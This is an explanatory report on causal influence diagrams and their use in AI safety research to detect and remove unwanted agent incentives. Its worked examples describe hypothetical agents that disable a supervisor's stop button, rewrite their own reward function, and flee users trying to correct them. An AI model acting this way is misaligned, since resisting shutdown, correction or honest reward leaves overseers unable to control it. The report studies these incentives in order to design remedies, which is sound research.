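# Causal influence diagrams for comparing proposals that remove unwanted AI incentives

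## Unwanted incentives and how a causal influence diagram is drawn

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. It shows what an agent controls, what information it has when it decides, and what brings it reward, with arrows for cause and effect. An agent here is any system that chooses its actions to maximize a number, called its reward or utility. The technique grew out of decision analysis, a field that helps people choose under uncertainty. Since 2019, AI safety researchers have used it to find which parts of the world an artificial agent has reason to influence, and to compare proposals for removing the incentives its designers did not intend.

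An unwanted incentive is a means to reward that the designer did not want the agent to use. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines the broader idea of an instrumental goal. An agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event raises the reward that the agent observes. A robot that earns reward for diamonds in a goal area has an instrumental goal to push diamonds there, as the designer intended. It may also have an instrumental goal to rewrite the program that counts the diamonds. The two goals differ only in whether the designer intended them, so a person still has to decide which incentives are objectionable. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues) lists incentives to avoid correction, to manipulate users and to influence the agent's own learning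 in inappropriate ways as typical examples.

Three kinds of proposals recur throughout this report. Off-switch indifference adjusts an agent's reward so that its expected utility is the same whether or not it is switched off. Fixes for reward tampering change what the agent optimizes, or where its reward comes from, so that it gains nothing by altering the process that computes the reward or the inputs to that process. Counterfactual oracles are question-answering systems rewarded for how accurate their answers would have been if nobody had read them, so they gain nothing from self-fulfilling prophecies.

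Such proposals are surprisingly hard to compare. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues observe in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) that much of the earlier work relied on philosophical argument or on mathematical models built for one particular incentive. Two such models can each support a theorem with no terms in common. In 2016, for instance, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if it acts optimally for a modified environment in which interruptions do not occur. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues point out that this definition does not specify the agent's incentives regarding interruptions. They also point out that Bill Hibbard showed his 2012 remedy for agents that feed themselves false observations works in specific cases, but that the general guarantee remained unclear. There is no common scale for judging which of the two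 ideas offers more protection.

In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Kumar and two colleagues, then at DeepMind, offered one notation for all of these proposals. They started by asking how reward modeling differs from cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, since both are schemes for making an agent learn what a human prefers. The existing literature made that question hard to answer. Once both schemes are drawn as diagrams, one can compare them by looking for arrows that appear in only one, though the modeler still chooses which variables to draw.

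### Nodes, arrows and policies

Each node in a causal influence diagram stands for a variable. A square is a decision node, whose value the agent chooses. A diamond is a utility node, which represents a number the agent tries to maximize. Every other node is a chance node, drawn as a circle. The arrows between nodes may never form a loop, so no variable can be its own cause.

A solid arrow into a chance or utility node stands for causal influence. If someone intervened to change a variable, the effects could spread forward along the arrows but never backward. An arrow into a decision node, usually dotted, is an information link. It shows that the agent has the value of the variable at the arrow's start available when it decides. The agent's choice can vary only with variables that have a link into the decision node.

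In an example from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, a machine learning system recommends a daily calorie intake, with the user's fitness as its objective. Fitness depends on calorie intake and physical activity. The system cannot measure activity, but it receives a step count from a fitness tracker. The diagram therefore has solid arrows from physical activity to both step count and fitness, and from calorie intake to fitness. A dotted arrow runs from step count to calorie intake. The absence of a dotted arrow from physical activity to calorie intake represents the assumption that the system has to rely on step count as a proxy for activity.

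The dotted arrows show only what the system has observed before it decides. Shachter, in *Model Building with Belief Networks and Influence Diagrams*, warns against reading them as a list of what a decision "depends upon". The best calorie figure depends on everything in the diagram, including how strongly fitness responds to food.

Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption than drawing one. If no chain of arrows leads from X to Y, X cannot affect Y, whatever numbers the model uses. If a chain does exist, X may affect Y, but it need not, because a variable doesn't have to depend on every variable with an arrow into it.

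The graph alone contains no numbers. To get a full model, one adds a probability distribution for each chance and utility node, which gives the chance of each of its values for every combination of values of its parents (the nodes with arrows into it). The decision node gets no distribution from the modeler, since the agent supplies that part. A rule for choosing is a policy, written π(d | pa), the probability of choosing d when the decision's parents have the values pa. Graph, numbers and policy together fix the probability of every possible course of events, and so they also fix an average for the total utility:

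V(π) = E[ sum of all utility nodes | π ]

This is the expected utility of the policy. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher V. Researchers using these diagrams normally assume that the agent follows an optimal policy, which is a strong assumption for any real system.

Probabilities alone cannot answer some counterfactual questions, such as whether a supervisor who switched off a machine would have done so, in the same mood, if the machine had behaved differently. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) uses a structural causal influence model for these questions. Each variable other than the decision is a fixed function of its parents and its own background term, and all the randomness is in the background terms. To find what would have happened under a different decision, one changes the decision and recomputes the other variables, keeping the background terms fixed.

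### A Markov decision process in three steps

Most agents decide more than once, and the standard model of such an agent is the Markov decision process. The next state of the world depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and each state brings a reward. In the running example of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, the agent moves around a grid and pushes rocks and diamonds. Its reward at every step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

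To draw three steps of this, put three circles in a row for the states, S1, S2 and S3. Each state has its own diamond, R1, R2 or R3. Between the states go two squares, A1 and A2, for the actions; the third state needs none because the episode ends there. The arrows are then:

- S1 → S2 → S3, since each state shapes the next
- A1 → S2 and A2 → S3, since actions change the state that follows
- S1 → R1, S2 → R2 and S3 → R3, since the reward depends on the state
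- dotted links S1 → A1 and S2 → A2, since the agent observes the current state before it acts

The agent maximizes the expected value of R1 + R2 + R3. The number of steps is arbitrary, but three are enough to show the pattern, which repeats in longer episodes.

The paths in this diagram show which rewards an action can affect. A1 affects R2 through S2, and R3 through S2 and S3. It has no path to R1, which the agent has already received or missed by the time it acts.

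One dotted link per action is enough here only because the agent knows the rules of its world, so the current state contains everything relevant about the past. If the agent does not know how reward depends on the state, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues add another circle, Θᴿ, for the unknown part of the reward function. Θᴿ has an arrow to every reward and no dotted link to any action. Earlier states, actions and rewards then need dotted links to later actions, because the agent uses these earlier events as evidence about Θᴿ.

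No arrow leads into Θᴿ, so the diagram assumes that the agent cannot change the reward function. This assumption is reasonable for a board game, but much less safe when the reward function is a program running on a nearby computer. Research on reward tampering begins by dropping it.

### Where the diagrams come from

Scientists have reasoned with diagrams of arrows between variables since the 1920s, when the geneticist Sewall Wright used them. Diagrams that also include decisions came out of intelligence work. According to *Comment on influence diagram retrospective* (2006), analysts first used them in 1973 to model political conflicts in the Persian Gulf and to measure the value of information that the US Defense Intelligence Agency was collecting. A decision tree would have needed too many branches, because it has one for every possible course of events. The decision analysts Ronald Howard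 and James Matheson wrote the classic paper on the method in the early 1980s, which a journal reprinted as Howard and Matheson (2005), *Influence Diagrams*. The method was appealing because computers could process the diagrams and laypeople could read them.

These early diagrams were not reliably causal. Heckerman and Shachter (1994), in *A Decision-Based View of Causality*, note that decision analysts had avoided the notion of cause, largely because it lacked a precise definition. They give the example of a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether you call heads or tails, so a diagram that records only probabilities and leaves out the coin needs no arrow from the bet to the win. Yet for any given toss, the bet determines whether you win. Heckerman and Shachter added conditions that require such an arrow, and called the result a causal influence diagram. The AI safety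 version is stricter because every arrow except the information links must have a causal interpretation, including arrows between variables that no decision affects. This interpretation comes from the causal graphs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams to games by giving each player its own decision and utility nodes. In its opening example, Alice may poison a tree that blocks her view of the ocean. Her neighbor Bob, who owns the tree, can see only that it looks sick and must decide whether to pay for a tree doctor.

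The main change in 2019 was the diagram's purpose. Howard and Matheson wanted to help someone make good decisions. Everitt, Carey and colleagues describe their work as the reverse. They assume that training will produce a good decision-maker, as judged by its objective, and use the diagram to predict what it will do. The approach is still in use. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) lists applications that include reward tampering, recommendation systems that polarize their users, and formal definitions of deception and manipulation. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) classes the method as descriptive, which seems right because a diagram can reveal an incentive, but someone still has to build a system without it.

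### The stop-button example

A small decision problem with specific numbers makes the proposals easier to compare. A machine is working on a task, and a supervisor can stop it by pressing a button. Before the supervisor acts, the machine makes one decision, D. It can leave the button alone, disable it, or press the button itself.

The button's state, B, is either pressed or unpressed. The supervisor presses the button with probability 0.4 if the machine leaves it alone and with probability 0 if the machine disables it. If the machine presses the button, B is certain to be pressed. The task output, W, is 10 if the button stays unpressed and 0 otherwise. The utility, U, is W, minus 1 for effort if the machine disables or presses the button.

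| Decision D | Probability that B is pressed | Expected output W | Cost | Expected utility U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0.4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Disable | 0 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| Press | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The machine disables the button, even though U does not reward survival or penalize supervision and has no term for the button. A working button lowers the machine's expected output by 4 units, and disabling it takes 1 unit of effort. Pressing the button is a bad option for the machine with these numbers, but the example includes it because a remedy that rewards the machine too much for being stopped would make pressing the best choice.

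In the diagram, D is a square, B and W are circles and U is a diamond. There are four arrows: D → B, B → W, W → U, and D → U, which represents the cost. No information link leads into D, since the machine observes nothing before it decides. The example's structural model needs one background term, the supervisor's intention, which is "press" with probability 0.4. B matches this intention if the machine chooses leave, and doesn't depend on it if the machine chooses disable or press.

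The incentive to disable the button comes from the path D → B → W → U. The decision changes the button, the button changes the output, and the machine maximizes the output. Compared with leaving the button alone, the machine gains 4 along this path by disabling it and loses 1 through the direct arrow, a net gain of 3. If the supervisor pressed the button only one time in twenty, the gain along the path would shrink to 0.5, less than the 1 lost to effort. The machine would then leave the button alone, even though the diagram would have the same arrows.

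## How incentives are read off a diagram

The arrows in a diagram show which incentives are possible, but they aren't enough to predict what the machine will choose. The stop-button diagram, for example, has the same arrows whether the numbers lead the machine to disable the button or to leave it alone. Working out which incentives are possible requires an exact definition of an incentive. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues define four kinds, each with a test that uses only the graph: value of information, response incentive, value of control and instrumental control incentive.

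### Interventions and nested counterfactuals

The definitions use the structural causal influence model, in which every variable except the decision is a function of its parents and a background term. Each variable has finitely many possible values, and the background terms are independent of one another. The agent's policy is the decision's function, and the decision's own background term allows the agent to randomize. Given a policy, a complete setting of the background terms, written ε, determines the value of every variable, and X(ε) is the value of X in that setting.

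An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. Y_x is the value that another variable, Y, would then have. A soft intervention instead gives X a different function of the same parents and background term.

A nested counterfactual feeds the result of one intervention into another. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a lecturer who may put a lecture online, which affects test results both directly and by changing attendance. One nested counterfactual is what the test results would be if the lecture were offline but attendance alone were as it would have been with the lecture online. To calculate this, one holds ε fixed and computes attendance with the lecture online, then computes the test results with the lecture offline and attendance set to that value.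 The result isolates the effect that runs through attendance.

### Useful and useless observations

A variable's value of information is the highest expected utility the agent can reach if it sees the variable before deciding, minus the highest it can reach if it doesn't. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) gives the example of a player who receives a utility of 1 for calling a fair coin correctly and 0 otherwise. The player's expected utility is 1 if they see the coin before calling it and 0.5 if they don't, so the coin's value of information is 0.5.

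A less obvious case in the stop-button example is the supervisor's intention, a chance node I with an arrow to the button B. If the machine could see I, it would leave the button alone when the supervisor did not mean to press it, for a utility of 10, and disable it otherwise, for a utility of 9. Its average utility would be 9.6, compared with 9 without the information, so the value of information of I is 0.6. We cannot calculate a value of information for B in the same way, because B lies downstream of the decision and an information link from B to the decision would create a cycle.

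The graph alone can often show that an observation is useless. The test is d-separation, a rule that determines whether one variable can still carry information about another once the values of certain others are known. To apply it, one checks each variable M on every path between the two, whichever way the arrows point. In a chain (X → M → Y) or a fork (X ← M → Y), information passes through M unless M is known. In a collider (X → M ← Y), information passes only if M or something downstream of M is known. For example, a burglar and a small earthquake can each set off an alarm. News of an earthquake normally has no bearing on whether there is a burglar, but if the alarm is ringing, that news makes a burglar less likely.

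A path is closed if information is blocked at one or more points along it. If every path between X and Y is closed, the known variables d-separate X from Y. X then provides no information about Y beyond what the known variables provide, whatever probabilities are assigned to the graph.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the test with their calorie recommender. They add an estimate of walking distance, which is noisy and based solely on the step count. Suppose that the recommender sees both the step count and the estimate. The arrows are:

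- physical activity → step count → walking distance
- physical activity → fitness ← calorie intake
- dotted links step count → calorie intake and walking distance → calorie intake

The test for walking distance treats the step count and the calorie decision as known. One path runs back from walking distance through step count and physical activity to fitness. This path is closed because the step count is in the middle of a chain and the recommender knows it. The path forward through calorie intake is closed for the same reason. Two more paths combine these routes. One goes back to the step count and then through calorie intake, and the other goes to calorie intake first and then back through the step count and physical activity. Both are closed because the recommender knows the step count. With all four paths closed, the walking distance estimate is useless to the recommender. The step count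 passes the test. The recommender doesn't know how active the user is, so the path back to physical activity and on to fitness is open. If the recommender no longer had the step count, the first path would open and the walking distance would become useful.

The general rule requires an information link from X to the decision, so we add one if it is missing. The diagram then admits value of information for X exactly when X is not d-separated from the utility nodes downstream of the decision, given the decision and everything else the agent sees. An information link that fails this test is called nonrequisite. Removing all the nonrequisite links gives the diagram's minimal reduction. In the calorie example, the minimal reduction is the original diagram without the dotted arrow from walking distance.

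Links that can each be erased without loss cannot always be erased together. If two thermometers are identical, someone who can read one gains nothing from the other, but discarding both would lose the temperature reading. Under the graph test, both links are requisite because each thermometer has an open path to the temperature. Everitt and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal policy that ignores every nonrequisite observation, so all nonrequisite links can be erased at once.

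### Response incentives

A policy responds to X if some intervention X = x would change the decision in at least one setting ε of the background terms, so that D_x(ε) ≠ D(ε). X has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. One such policy is not enough, because an optimal policy may react to X for no reason. A diagram admits a response incentive on X exactly when its minimal reduction contains a directed path from X to the decision.

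*Agent Incentives* applies this to a university that predicts the grades of its applicants. The predictor sees each applicant's gender and high school. In the assumed diagram, race influences an applicant's high school, high school influences education, and education influences the grade, while gender influences none of these. The link from gender to the prediction is nonrequisite, so there is no response incentive on gender. The diagram admits a response incentive on race, even though the predictor never sees it, because the path from race through high school to the prediction remains in the minimal reduction. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes this incentive.

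In this example, race can have a response incentive without having value of information, and vice versa. When the predictor can see an applicant's high school, learning their race would add nothing, but the prediction may still respond to race. When the high school is hidden, race may be worth knowing, but the prediction cannot respond to it. The response incentive is more relevant to fairness because, if race has one, then under every optimal policy some applicants would have received a different prediction had their race been different.

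An agent can have a response incentive on a supervisor's instructions without obeying them. Everitt and colleagues mention a shutdown button as a case where designers may want such an incentive. But if the stop-button example includes an information link from the supervisor's intention I to the machine's decision, the only optimal policy is to disable the button when the supervisor means to press it and leave it alone otherwise. The machine therefore has a response incentive on the supervisor's intention even though it acts against that intention.

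### Value of control and instrumental control incentives

The value of control of a variable is how much the best expected utility would rise if the agent could also choose any function for that variable (a soft intervention). In Carey's coin game it is again 0.5, because a player who controls the coin can make it land heads every time and call heads. A diagram admits positive value of control for X exactly when its minimal reduction has a directed path from X to a utility node. If the path runs through the decision, the agent gains from a more informative observation, as the calorie recommender would from a more accurate step counter.

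Real agents rarely have such powers. An instrumental control incentive takes account of this by asking whether the agent's own decision matters through its effect on X. Let d be an alternative to the decision that the agent actually takes, and let X_d be the value X would have had under d. Write U[X_d] for the utility when X takes the value X_d but the agent's decision stays as it was. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, under every optimal policy, some possible observation pa and some alternative d give

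E( U[X_d] | pa ) ≠ E( U | pa )

The formula in *Agent Incentives* does not specify d, but Carey and colleagues say explicitly that one alternative decision is enough. A diagram admits the incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node.

For the button in the stop-button example, the calculation is short. The machine observes nothing, so pa drops out. Its only optimal policy is to disable the button, which earns 9. Take "leave" as the alternative. Under "leave", the button would follow the supervisor's intention:

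- with probability 0.4 the supervisor means to press, so B is pressed and W is 0; the machine has still spent 1 on disabling, so U is −1
- with probability 0.6 the supervisor does not, so B stays unpressed and W is 10; after the same cost, U is 9

The average is 0.4 × (−1) + 0.6 × 9 = 5. Since 5 differs from 9, the machine has an instrumental control incentive on the button. Leaving the button alone would give 6, but the nested counterfactual gives 5 because it changes only the button's behavior and still subtracts 1 for the machine's effort.

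The same method gives all four notions for each variable in the example. The machine receives no information before it decides, as in the original version.

| Variable | Value of information | Response incentive | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's intention, I | 0.6 | none | 1 | none |
| Button, B | undefined | none | 1 | present |
| Task output, W | undefined | none | 1 | present |

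The machine would earn 10 instead of 9 if it could make the supervisor permanently want not to press the button, so the supervisor's intention has value of control. But no arrow leads from the machine's decision to the intention, so the machine has no instrumental control incentive on it. The button and the output have identical entries, although the designer wants the machine to control the output and leave the button alone.

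Instrumental control incentives do not cover side effects. If disabling the button also set off a fire alarm that had no effect on utility, the optimal policy would set off the alarm every time, but there would be no instrumental control incentive on the alarm. Carey defines a broader notion, the impact incentive, which covers variables that an agent affects either for gain or as a predictable side effect. Definitions of intention are a narrower alternative, since they pick out the effects that explain why a policy is optimal.

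### How the definitions changed

The instrumental control incentive was a later addition. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an "observation incentive" as positive value of information and an "intervention incentive" as positive value of control. A year later, Carey and colleagues pointed out that these notions overstate the incentives that shape an agent's choices, because they include things the agent cannot bring about or find out. By these definitions, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, and a pilot has an observation incentive for altitude even if the altitude sensors are broken beyond repair.

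The 2020 preprint added two notions to the existing two. Response incentives require a path from the variable to the decision, and control incentives require a path from the decision to the variable. In 2021, *Agent Incentives* kept all four notions but restored the decision-analysis names of the two older ones and renamed the control incentive an instrumental control incentive.

An "intervention incentive" in a 2019 paper, written before the change, does not imply that the agent can influence the variable. But if a diagram admits no intervention incentive on a variable, it also admits no instrumental control incentive on it.

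### What a path proves

All four tests are sound and complete. As Carey explains, a test is sound if, whenever it rules out an incentive for a graph, the incentive is absent from every decision problem with that graph. It is complete if it rules out the incentive whenever the graph alone could justify doing so.

The proof for the instrumental control incentive has two parts, soundness and completeness. For soundness, suppose no path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d always equals X, or X cannot affect the utility, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. Either way, the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive. For completeness, suppose there is such a path. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let each later variable on the path copy the one before it, and set everything else to 0. The optimal decision is 1,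 which gives a utility of 1. If X instead took the value it has under decision 0, the utility would be 0. So at least one model on the graph has the incentive.

Value of information needs a more elaborate construction, because an open path shows only that the observation and the utility may be statistically related, and that relation need not change the best utility the agent can reach. Everitt and colleagues therefore build a puzzle along the path, using a row of hidden signs, each +1 or −1 at random. The agent earns 1 if its decision matches the last sign and loses 1 if it does not. The observation in question reveals the first sign, and the agent's other observations reveal only whether neighboring signs agree. An agent with all of these observations can work along the row to the last sign, but without the first sign, the other observations don't help it.

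Completeness requires only a single contrived model like this, so a path on its own is weak evidence that a real system has the incentive. In the stop-button diagram, if the output were 10 whether or not someone pressed the button, the incentive would be gone, but the diagram could still include the arrow from B to W. Effects along two different paths can also cancel out. A missing path is much stronger evidence, because it rules out the incentive for every choice of numbers. A remedy that removes an arrow therefore gives a stronger guarantee than one that depends on a careful choice of rewards.

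Neither the path test nor the definition gives the size or direction of an incentive. If the supervisor presses one time in twenty, the machine leaves the button alone and expects 9.5. It would have earned 10 if the button had behaved as under "disable". The two numbers differ, so the machine has an instrumental control incentive on a button that it does not touch. The machine can also press the button itself, and this third option creates an incentive even if the supervisor never presses. The machine then earns 10 by leaving the button alone. It would earn 0 if the button behaved as it does when the machine presses it, so it has an incentive to keep the button unpressed, which it satisfies by doing nothing. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not help compare the strength of incentives. To find out whether a machine will disable its off-switch, one has to compare the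 expected utilities of its options.

A missing path rules out an incentive only if the diagram is correct, so someone who forgets an arrow will rule out incentives that exist. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable is a proxy for it, because an incentive to control the proxy may lead to the same decisions.

The arrows also have to be causal, except in the analysis of value of information, where statistical dependence is enough. *Agent Incentives* includes pairs of diagrams that have the same probabilities under every policy, but only one diagram in each pair shows the right incentives. For example, if one variable causes another and the agent sees only the effect, reversing the arrow between them can leave every probability unchanged, but the reversed diagram wrongly shows that the agent's decision cannot respond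 to the cause. Everitt, Fox and colleagues likewise note in *Incentives from a causal perspective* that some incentives can be inferred only from a causal model.

### More than one decision

*Agent Incentives* proves its four theorems for diagrams with a single decision. These diagrams can still represent systems that make one prediction or recommendation at a time. They can also represent an agent in a Markov decision process if one treats the choice of a whole policy as the decision, or if one fixes the policy for later actions and studies only the first. In the three-step process of the previous section, the second approach would make A2 an ordinary chance node with a known function, leaving A1 as the only decision.

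For diagrams with several decisions, researchers have made the most progress on value of information. Van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams*, proved the first complete test. Their procedure erases nonrequisite (useless) links one at a time, rechecking the rest after each step because erasing one link can make another useless. The order of erasing doesn't affect the final graph, and an observation can have positive value for a decision exactly when its link remains in that graph. For example, suppose an early decision's only effect is that it is observed at a later decision, where everything observed at the early decision is also observed. The link between the two decisions is useless. Once it is erased, the early decision affects no utility, so the links into it are useless as well.

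One of the theorem's two restrictions is that it does not cover an agent's observations of its own past decisions. If D affects the utility both directly and through a later decision D' made after observing D, the procedure keeps the link from D to D'. But the link has no value, because the agent can fix its choice for D in advance and choose D' without observing D.

The other restriction is that the diagram must be soluble, meaning that one can always choose the best rule for a decision without knowing which rules the earlier decisions followed. An agent that remembers everything it saw and did meets this condition, as does one that forgets only what is no longer useful. In Carey's example of a diagram that isn't soluble, two decisions affect the same utility, and each is made without observing the other, though knowing it would help.

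When Carey wrote in 2024, there was still no complete test for insoluble diagrams. He narrowed the gap by showing that in many of them, an observation can be useful where the strongest existing test fails to prove it useless. He also discusses several ways to extend the other incentive notions to more than one decision. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* extends the models themselves to decisions that recur over time and to decisions with constraints, such as those of a consumer who cannot spend more than the money at hand. Its main results are about splitting such models into parts and solving them efficiently.

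## Planning with the current reward function

The Markov decision process in the first section has no arrows from the agent's actions to its reward function. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues add these arrows to model reward-function tampering, then look for ways of planning that leave the agent with no reason to change that function.

### A reward function within the agent's reach

In their model, the reward at time t is

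R_t = R(S_t; Θ_t)

Here R is a fixed formula with adjustable settings, and Θ_t gives their values at time t. Θ_t therefore determines the implemented reward function, which computes the agent's reward. Θ* represents the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the user has in mind. The user hopes that Θ_t matches Θ*, or will come to match it as feedback arrives. This depends on conditions such as nobody editing the source code or faking the feedback. An agent tampers with the reward function if it influences Θ_t by making one of these conditions fail.

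To draw this, take the three-step diagram and add a row of circles, Θ1, Θ2 and Θ3, along with these arrows:

- Θ1 → Θ2 → Θ3, since settings persist unless something changes them
- Θ* → Θ1, Θ2 and Θ3, since the user chooses and updates the settings
- A1 → Θ2 and A2 → Θ3, since the agent's actions can change the settings
- Θ1 → R1, Θ2 → R2 and Θ3 → R3, since the settings determine how each state is scored
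- dotted links Θ1 → A1 and Θ2 → A2, since the agent can read the current settings

The first action now has two kinds of route to the last reward. One runs through the states, A1 → S2 → S3 → R3, which is how the designer wants the agent to earn its reward. The other runs through the settings, A1 → Θ2 → Θ3 → R3, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the reward function.

A version of the rocks-and-diamonds gridworld makes the incentive concrete. Two of the tiles hold the settings, and the reward at each step is

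Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

At the start, Θ_diamond is 1 and Θ_rock is −1, as the user wants. Whenever the agent stands on one of the two tiles, the corresponding setting flips between 1 and −1. With one diamond and one rock in the goal area, the reward is 0 under the original settings and 2 after Θ_rock flips to 1. An agent that maximizes its total reward will flip Θ_rock and then fill the goal area with rocks and diamonds.

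Reward tampering has partial precedents outside gridworlds. Some versions of a Super Mario game contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain sequences of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set its own score. In a 1954 experiment, rats that could press a button to stimulate their own pleasure centers through an electrode kept pressing it and forgot to eat and sleep.

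### Scoring the future by today's settings

The remedy changes one subscript. A standard agent at time t chooses its actions to maximize the expected value of

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_{t+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

where m is the last step. An agent that uses current-reward-function optimization maximizes the expected value of

R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + … + R(S_m; Θ_t)

The agent still predicts future states, but it scores them all by the current reward settings, Θ_t, which its action at time t comes too late to affect. In the gridworld, a future in which the agent flips the rock tile and delivers one rock and one diamond scores 0 by the original settings, while a future with the diamond alone scores 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language account of the work, explains that the agent looks at the current reward description, sees that it should collect diamonds, and heads for the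 diamond.

To plan with the current reward function, the agent must be able to compute the reward of a state it has never visited. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this query access to the reward function. In the gridworld, the designers can provide it by giving the agent the reward formula and telling it which two tiles hold the settings.

Planning with a model of the world does not by itself stop an agent from flipping the tiles, because many model-based agents learn to predict the reward signal. If such an agent wanders over the tiles a few times, a good model will learn that high reward follows a flip, and the agent will then plan to flip them. The current reward function does not reward flipping, because it scores only where the rocks and diamonds are.

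The new formula has an awkward consequence. Each action serves the settings in force when the agent takes it, so if the settings change, the agent may undo its own work. Suppose that it earns reward for both rocks and diamonds until some moment, and only for diamonds afterward. It may carry rocks into the goal area and later carry them out again to make room. Economists and decision theorists call such behavior time-inconsistent. A planning agent has to assume something about what it will do later, and the formula doesn't specify what. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues describe two options, which they call TI-considering and TI-ignoring, with TI short for time-inconsistency. (Earlier versions of their work use "TI-aware" and "TI-unaware".)

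### An agent that foresees its own change of goals

A TI-considering agent predicts that its later actions will follow the reward function settings in force at the time. It plans backward from the last decision. For each state and combination of settings possible at that point, it works out which action scores best under those settings. It then does the same for each earlier decision, taking the later actions as given. At the present decision, it picks the action whose consequences score best under the current settings.

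The diagram for this agent looks like a game between two players. A1 belongs to the present agent and A2 to its later self, and each has its own utility nodes. Write R3¹ for the last reward as scored by Θ1, and R3² for the same reward as scored by Θ2. The present agent cares about R3¹, which has arrows from S3 and Θ1 but none from Θ2. The direct route from the settings to the reward is therefore gone. But the later self reads Θ2 before it acts, so a longer route remains:

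A1 → Θ2 → A2 → S3 → R3¹

If the agent aims to have a diamond in the goal area at step 3, and the second action is needed to put it there, then its later self must also pursue diamonds. The agent gains nothing by making its reward easier to earn, but it now has a reason to keep its reward function as it is.

A TI-considering agent resists changes to its reward function, which helps when the threat is an accident or an attacker but does harm when the user wants to correct a mistake. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues imagine a gridworld in which an expert who knows the right settings and a fool who approves of everything both chase the agent to give it feedback. The agent runs from both. Once one of them catches it, the agent adopts that character's settings and from then on runs only from the other.

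### An agent that plans as if its goals were fixed

A TI-ignoring agent plans as though it will choose all its later actions by today's settings, Θ_t. It compares complete policies, uses Θ_t to score the future each would produce, and takes the first action of the best one. At the next step, it plans again with the settings in place at that time. It doesn't need to plan backward or predict future settings.

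In the diagram of this agent's plan, A1 and A2 belong to the same player, and the link that gives A2 its objective comes from Θ1, not Θ2. A1 can still change Θ2, but no path leads from Θ2 to R2¹ or R3¹, so the diagram admits no instrumental control incentive on the reward function, whatever numbers one adds. The diagram describes the world incorrectly, because the real A2 will follow Θ2. The agent has no incentive to tamper only because it plans with this false model of its own future. Koen Holtman later used the same device in designing an agent with an input terminal for its reward function.

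Both agents maximize the same expression, R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + … + R(S_m; Θ_t), so the two proposals look identical if you compare only their utility formulas. Their graphs differ in the path through Θ2 and A2.

A two-move example shows how much the difference matters. Suppose the user wants diamonds, but the implemented reward function mistakenly gives 1 for a rock in the goal area and −1 for a diamond. On its first move, the agent can avoid the user, let the user swap the two numbers, or rewrite the function so that it gives 10 for an empty goal area and 0 otherwise. On its second move, it can push one object into the goal area or do nothing. The table shows the score each kind of agent expects from each first move.

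| First move | What the agent then does | Standard agent | TI-considering | TI-ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user | delivers a rock | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Accept the correction | delivers a diamond | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Rewrite the function | delivers nothing | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The standard agent rewrites the reward function. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and delivers a rock. The TI-ignoring agent expects to deliver a rock whichever of the three moves it makes, so it has no preference among them. If avoiding the user or rewriting the function takes any effort, the agent accepts the correction and ends up delivering a diamond.

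When the settings are on tiles, the outcomes are reversed. A TI-considering agent that starts with the right settings walks around the tiles and delivers diamonds. A TI-ignoring agent walks over both tiles if that is the shortest way to the diamond, and its reward function then favors rocks in the goal area and diamonds outside it. Which agent does better depends on whether the likely changes to its reward function are corrections or accidents.

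In the stop-button example, both versions of the agent would disable the button, because it affects the task output and not the reward function. But suppose that pressing the button instead gave the machine a new reward function that favors idleness, and that the machine then decided whether to work. A TI-considering machine would still expect 6 from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it. A TI-ignoring machine would expect to keep working even if the button were pressed, so it would expect 10 from leaving the button alone and 9 from disabling it, and would leave it alone. Ignoring a coming change in this way resembles Orseau and Armstrong's safe interruptibility, in which an agent acts as if interruptions did not occur.

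### What indifference costs

An agent that doesn't care whether its reward function changes also doesn't care who changes it. *Vulnerabilities in CDT and TI-unaware agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that anyone could offer a TI-ignoring agent one unit of utility in exchange for changing its values. The agent would accept, because it gains utility and doesn't mind the change. In the two-move example, a bribe of any size would make it choose the rewritten function. This objection seems correct, and the vulnerability comes from the same indifference that makes the agent accept corrections.

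Everitt, Hutter and colleagues acknowledge related weaknesses. A TI-ignoring agent won't prevent the user from changing its reward function, but it also won't maintain or repair the equipment the user needs to change it. It also acts on its current reward function even when it knows that function is about to change. For example, if the agent is rewarded for diamonds now and knows the user is about to stop rewarding them, it will still start a diamond-making process that nobody can stop.

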